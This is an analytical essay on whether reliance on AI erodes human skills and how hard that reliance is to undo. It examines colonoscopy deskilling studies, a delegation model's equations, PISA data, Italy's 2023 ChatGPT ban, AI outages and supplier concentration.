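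The doctors' results with the software are also puzzling, because trials generally find that AI raises detection. When they used it, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had lost more skill than the software could make up for. A change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the software.

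Doctors found adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients before the AI software arrived, and afterwards in 253 with it on and 224 with it off. If AI caused the whole fall, a clinic that gave up the software would miss adenomas in 29 more patients per 1,000 than if it kept using it. Adopting the software would already have reduced detection by 31 patients per 1,000, and keeping it would not reverse that loss.

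*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and treated it as an early signal. A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory test.

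| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final detection rate differed significantly from its first. If the experienced doctors' rate had fallen by a fifth, as the Polish doctors' did, it would have been about 22 per cent, just outside the study's margin of error.

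The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss fades once the AI is gone. But the Norwegian study has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Beginners also normally improve over two years, which could hide a loss.

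The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on that study, calls it a reassuring signal. The result is reassuring about doctors who still regularly work without AI, but it is little evidence about those who never do.

### A model of skill and delegation

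Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when the loss of skill becomes irreversible. Their main equation is:

*dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD*

*H* is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *D* is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The left-hand side is how fast skill changes. The first term on the right is learning, which happens only on the work people still do themselves (1 − *D*). Learning is slow for beginners, who have little to build on, and for experts, who have little left to learn. The second term is forgetting. The rates *α* and *β* set how fast people learn and forget, and *ε*, which is 0.01 in most of the paper, lets people start again from nothing with the help of teaching.

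If people delegate everything, *D* is 1 and the learning term disappears. At a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week, they lose about 2 per cent of their remaining skill each week. After 12 weeks they have e^(−0.02 × 12) = 0.79 of it left. This loss of about 21 per cent matches the Polish study because Park and colleagues chose the rate to match it, so the match is not evidence for the equation.

They also describe the Polish doctors as using AI continuously, but the doctors used it in only 734 of the 1,382 later examinations, or 53 per cent. If they lost a fifth of their skill while delegating about half their work, the rate of loss under full delegation would have to be nearly twice as high.

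A second equation describes how much people delegate. They delegate more when AI is better than they are, and when others around them do so. The quality of the AI is *K*, where 1 means that it matches a human expert. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different values of *K*, and found that skill collapsed over a narrow range:

| Quality of the AI (*K*) | Human skill at the end (*H*) |
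|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

They put the threshold near 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied their assumptions. In their comparison of test scores, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and later models scored well above that. They add that such tests probably overstate what AI can do in real work.

The threshold comes from random variation in the simulation. In the equations alone, people with full skill who delegate nothing stay that way until AI fully matches them, at *K* = 1. In the simulation, some people start delegating heavily by chance before that point, and others follow because of social pressure. This might well happen in a real profession, but nobody has observed it, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

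### Whether a fifth of the work is enough practice

The proposed remedy is to reserve 20 per cent of tasks for people, roughly one day a week without AI. At *K* = 0.9, this raises skill at the end of the simulation from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as 92 per cent more capability, but they are wrong to say that it preserves most of people's capability, because people end up with less than a third of full skill. Skill stays above one half, at 0.528, only when people do 40 per cent of the work themselves.

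The equation shows why a fifth may be too little. Skill stops changing when learning and forgetting balance, and if we ignore the tiny *ε*, this happens at:

*H = 1 − βD / (α(1 − D))*

For people who delegate four-fifths of their work, the formula becomes 1 − 4*β*/*α*. They keep at least half of their full skill only if they learn at least eight times as fast as they forget. If they learn less than four times as fast, their skill eventually falls almost to zero despite the weekly practice.

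Doctors at the Polish clinics performed 47 per cent of the later examinations without AI, more than twice the recommended 20 per cent, and detection still fell. If it fell because they were forgetting their skills, following the recommendation would probably not have prevented it. If they still had the skills but paid less attention on days without AI, they might need reminders more than practice.

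Practice can still be worthwhile, and the US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often. But the right amount of practice depends on the skill, and calculating it with the model requires reliable learning and forgetting rates.

### How long it takes to relearn

*The enrichment paradox* claims that lost skill is almost impossible to recover. Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain its skill. They base this on a recovery time of roughly 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α* when *ε* is 0.01.

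That figure is right only if learning never speeds up. People with zero skill learn at a speed of 0.01*α*, and at that speed they would take 100/*α* to reach full skill. But once they have a tenth of full skill, they learn at 0.11 × 0.9 × *α*, or about 0.1*α*, which is ten times as fast.

With AI removed (*D* = 0), the equation has an exact solution. The time to get from zero to any level *H* is:

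*t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))*

Regaining half of full skill takes ln(102)/(1.01*α*), or about 4.6/*α*, and more than half of that time goes on reaching the first tenth. In the simulations *α* is 0.05, so the recovery takes about 92 units of time. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, although the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 for the same *ε*.

Recovery therefore depends mainly on how fast people learn, and the paper uses three very different rates.

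| Learning rate *α* | Where the paper uses it | Time from zero to half of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitting the colonoscopy study and three others | 4.6 units |
| 0.05 | Simulations | 92 units |
| 0.013 | School test scores | 352 units |

If the units are weeks, as in the colonoscopy case, recovery would take about a month at the first rate and just under two years at the second. The third rate comes from data covering two decades, so its unit is presumably a year, and recovery would take about 350 years. The claim about centuries therefore holds only if the school estimate is right and also applies to other skills.

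People also have to stop delegating or delegate much less. In the simulations, where the learning rate is 0.05 and the forgetting rate is 0.03, skill cannot recover from near zero unless people do more than 37.5 per cent of the work themselves. They may not want to, because the AI is still available and is now far better than they are. In this model, people stay dependent mostly because they keep delegating, which an employer or a law could change.

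Two years of relearning may be far too long. A translation agency could perhaps survive at half its former quality, but a hospital or an air traffic control centre could not. The equation also assumes that somebody can teach. A profession that lost its last practitioners, as some trades did when electricity and tractors arrived, might have an *ε* much lower than 0.01, although books and recordings would help. Even if *ε* were 0.001, the time to reach half of full skill would rise only to about 6.9/*α*, because the slow start is only part of the relearning time.

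### What school test scores can show

The paper takes its slowest learning rate and much of its statistical support from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score in OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the share of each country's population on the internet as a stand-in for delegation. The fitted equation accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores.

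These scores are poor evidence about AI. The last tests took place in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. Being online also doesn't show that students are delegating mathematics, because a teenager may use her smartphone to avoid her homework, to get help with it, or to watch football.

The close fit is less impressive than it sounds because countries' scores differ much more from one another than from year to year, so any model that starts each country near its own first score will account for most of the variation. Internet use rose almost everywhere during these years, but so did many other things that might affect schools. The average score fell 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues correctly reply that the decline began earlier, but they accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

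They also use a more relevant experiment, in which Bastani and colleagues let students practise with GPT-4. After four 90-minute sessions, these students took an exam without AI and scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did no worse than that comparison group. The model that draws on this experiment counts the 17 per cent as forgetting, but the students had probably never learned the material. This affects whether a profession can stop relying on AI, because experienced doctors can refresh an old skill, while young doctors who trained with AI from the start may never have learned it.

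### Italy without ChatGPT

Besides studying what people can still do without AI, researchers can measure dependence by looking at what happens when AI is taken away. This happened in Italy on 1 April 2023, when the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. The ban ended four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

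Within weeks, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) had compared Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* reported that the Italian programmers' output had fallen by about half for two working days and then recovered.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of the ban. The overall output of experienced developers showed no systematic change, though they did slightly less bug fixing and other routine work. Less experienced developers did better for a couple of days and were about 10 per cent more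 likely to produce something.

The beginners may have gained because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and people overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. AI has since become much better at programming, so a ban today would be unlikely to help beginners in this way.

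Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When it came back, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 per cent more. In this study, beginners gained the most output from having ChatGPT, the opposite of what the four-day study implied.

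The longer study is probably the better guide to how much developers lose without ChatGPT, since they can put off a difficult task for four days but not for four weeks. Its figure is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them had used it, a 6.4 per cent fall overall would mean a fall of about 26 per cent among users.

The ban affected financial analysts too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened and that small and new companies lost more of their stock value than others,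 so the ban hurt some investors who had never used ChatGPT.

Italians still had plenty of substitutes for ChatGPT, including GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that many did. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether such workarounds distorted their results and concluded that any effect was probably small.

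Most importantly, Italy banned ChatGPT only four months after its release. Italian programmers had spent their careers writing code without it and had not had time to forget how. The episode shows that withdrawing one AI product caused little disruption in the spring of 2023, roughly as one would expect when people had only just adopted the technology.

### When the service fails

AI services also fail without warning, so researchers can study many small interruptions in access. *AIDA* (2026) matches a register of AI outages with records from two blockchains, public ledgers on which people trade cryptocurrency. Trading programs on these ledgers compete to profit from price differences and from other people's orders. Anyone can see when a developer adds a new program and when an existing one trades.

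During AI outages, developers created fewer trading programs, but the programs already running traded as usual. Developers also created non-trading programs at the usual rate, so a general slowdown on the blockchains is unlikely to explain the drop. Developers evidently relied on AI to write the trading programs but not to run them.

An outage left the trading running but made it harder to redirect, because developers change what their programs do by writing new code. A bank whose engineers could no longer alter its software without AI would have the same problem. During an AI outage, payments would still go through, but any faults in them would continue, and customers might see nothing wrong. An outage of a few hours would rarely do much damage, but one that lasted weeks could leave the bank unable to respond to a fraud or a change in the law.

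The traders are an unusual group, and many of them could presumably have written the code by hand but chose to wait for the service to return. Short outages cannot show whether developers delayed their work because they had forgotten how to program or because they preferred to wait.

### Stopping one model and doing without AI

People can still stop individual AI models. Italy blocked one for a month, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release while it kept selling other models. Neither decision required anyone to do without AI, because other models were available.

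A substitute that works for one customer may not work for all of them at once. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of the AI that a country's firms use, and each could increase its output by a quarter at short notice. If one company fails, the other four can replace its output, since 4 × 20 × 0.25 = 20. If two fail, the remaining three can replace only 15 of the missing 40 percentage points, and firms with backup contracts would be competing for the same spare capacity. A flaw common to all the models, or a shortage of the chips they run on, would leave no substitute.

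The only alternative would then be to work without AI, which would reduce output more now than in 2023, at least in software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI multiplied a developer's output by an estimated 1.46. Even if its developers had forgotten nothing, their output would fall by 32 per cent without AI (1 − 1/1.46). That is five times the Italian figure, though the company was unusually keen on AI and the Italian average includes people who did not use it.

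Losing a third of its output would hurt the company but not ruin it, since it was in business in early 2025 with even less output per developer. Undoing its reliance on AI would therefore be expensive but is still possible. That could change if the company promised customers more than its staff could deliver without AI, or cut staff because AI had made them more productive. A firm founded this year with five employees and heavy use of AI may already be unable to undo its reliance, because it has never had an older method to return to.

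Firms could find out how dependent they are by deliberately switching AI off, as the Polish clinics did on some days for a trial, but they would have to keep it off for long enough. The four-day study of the Italian ban found almost no effect on experienced developers, while the four-week study found a clear one. A firm that tried a single day without AI would mostly learn how much work its staff could postpone.
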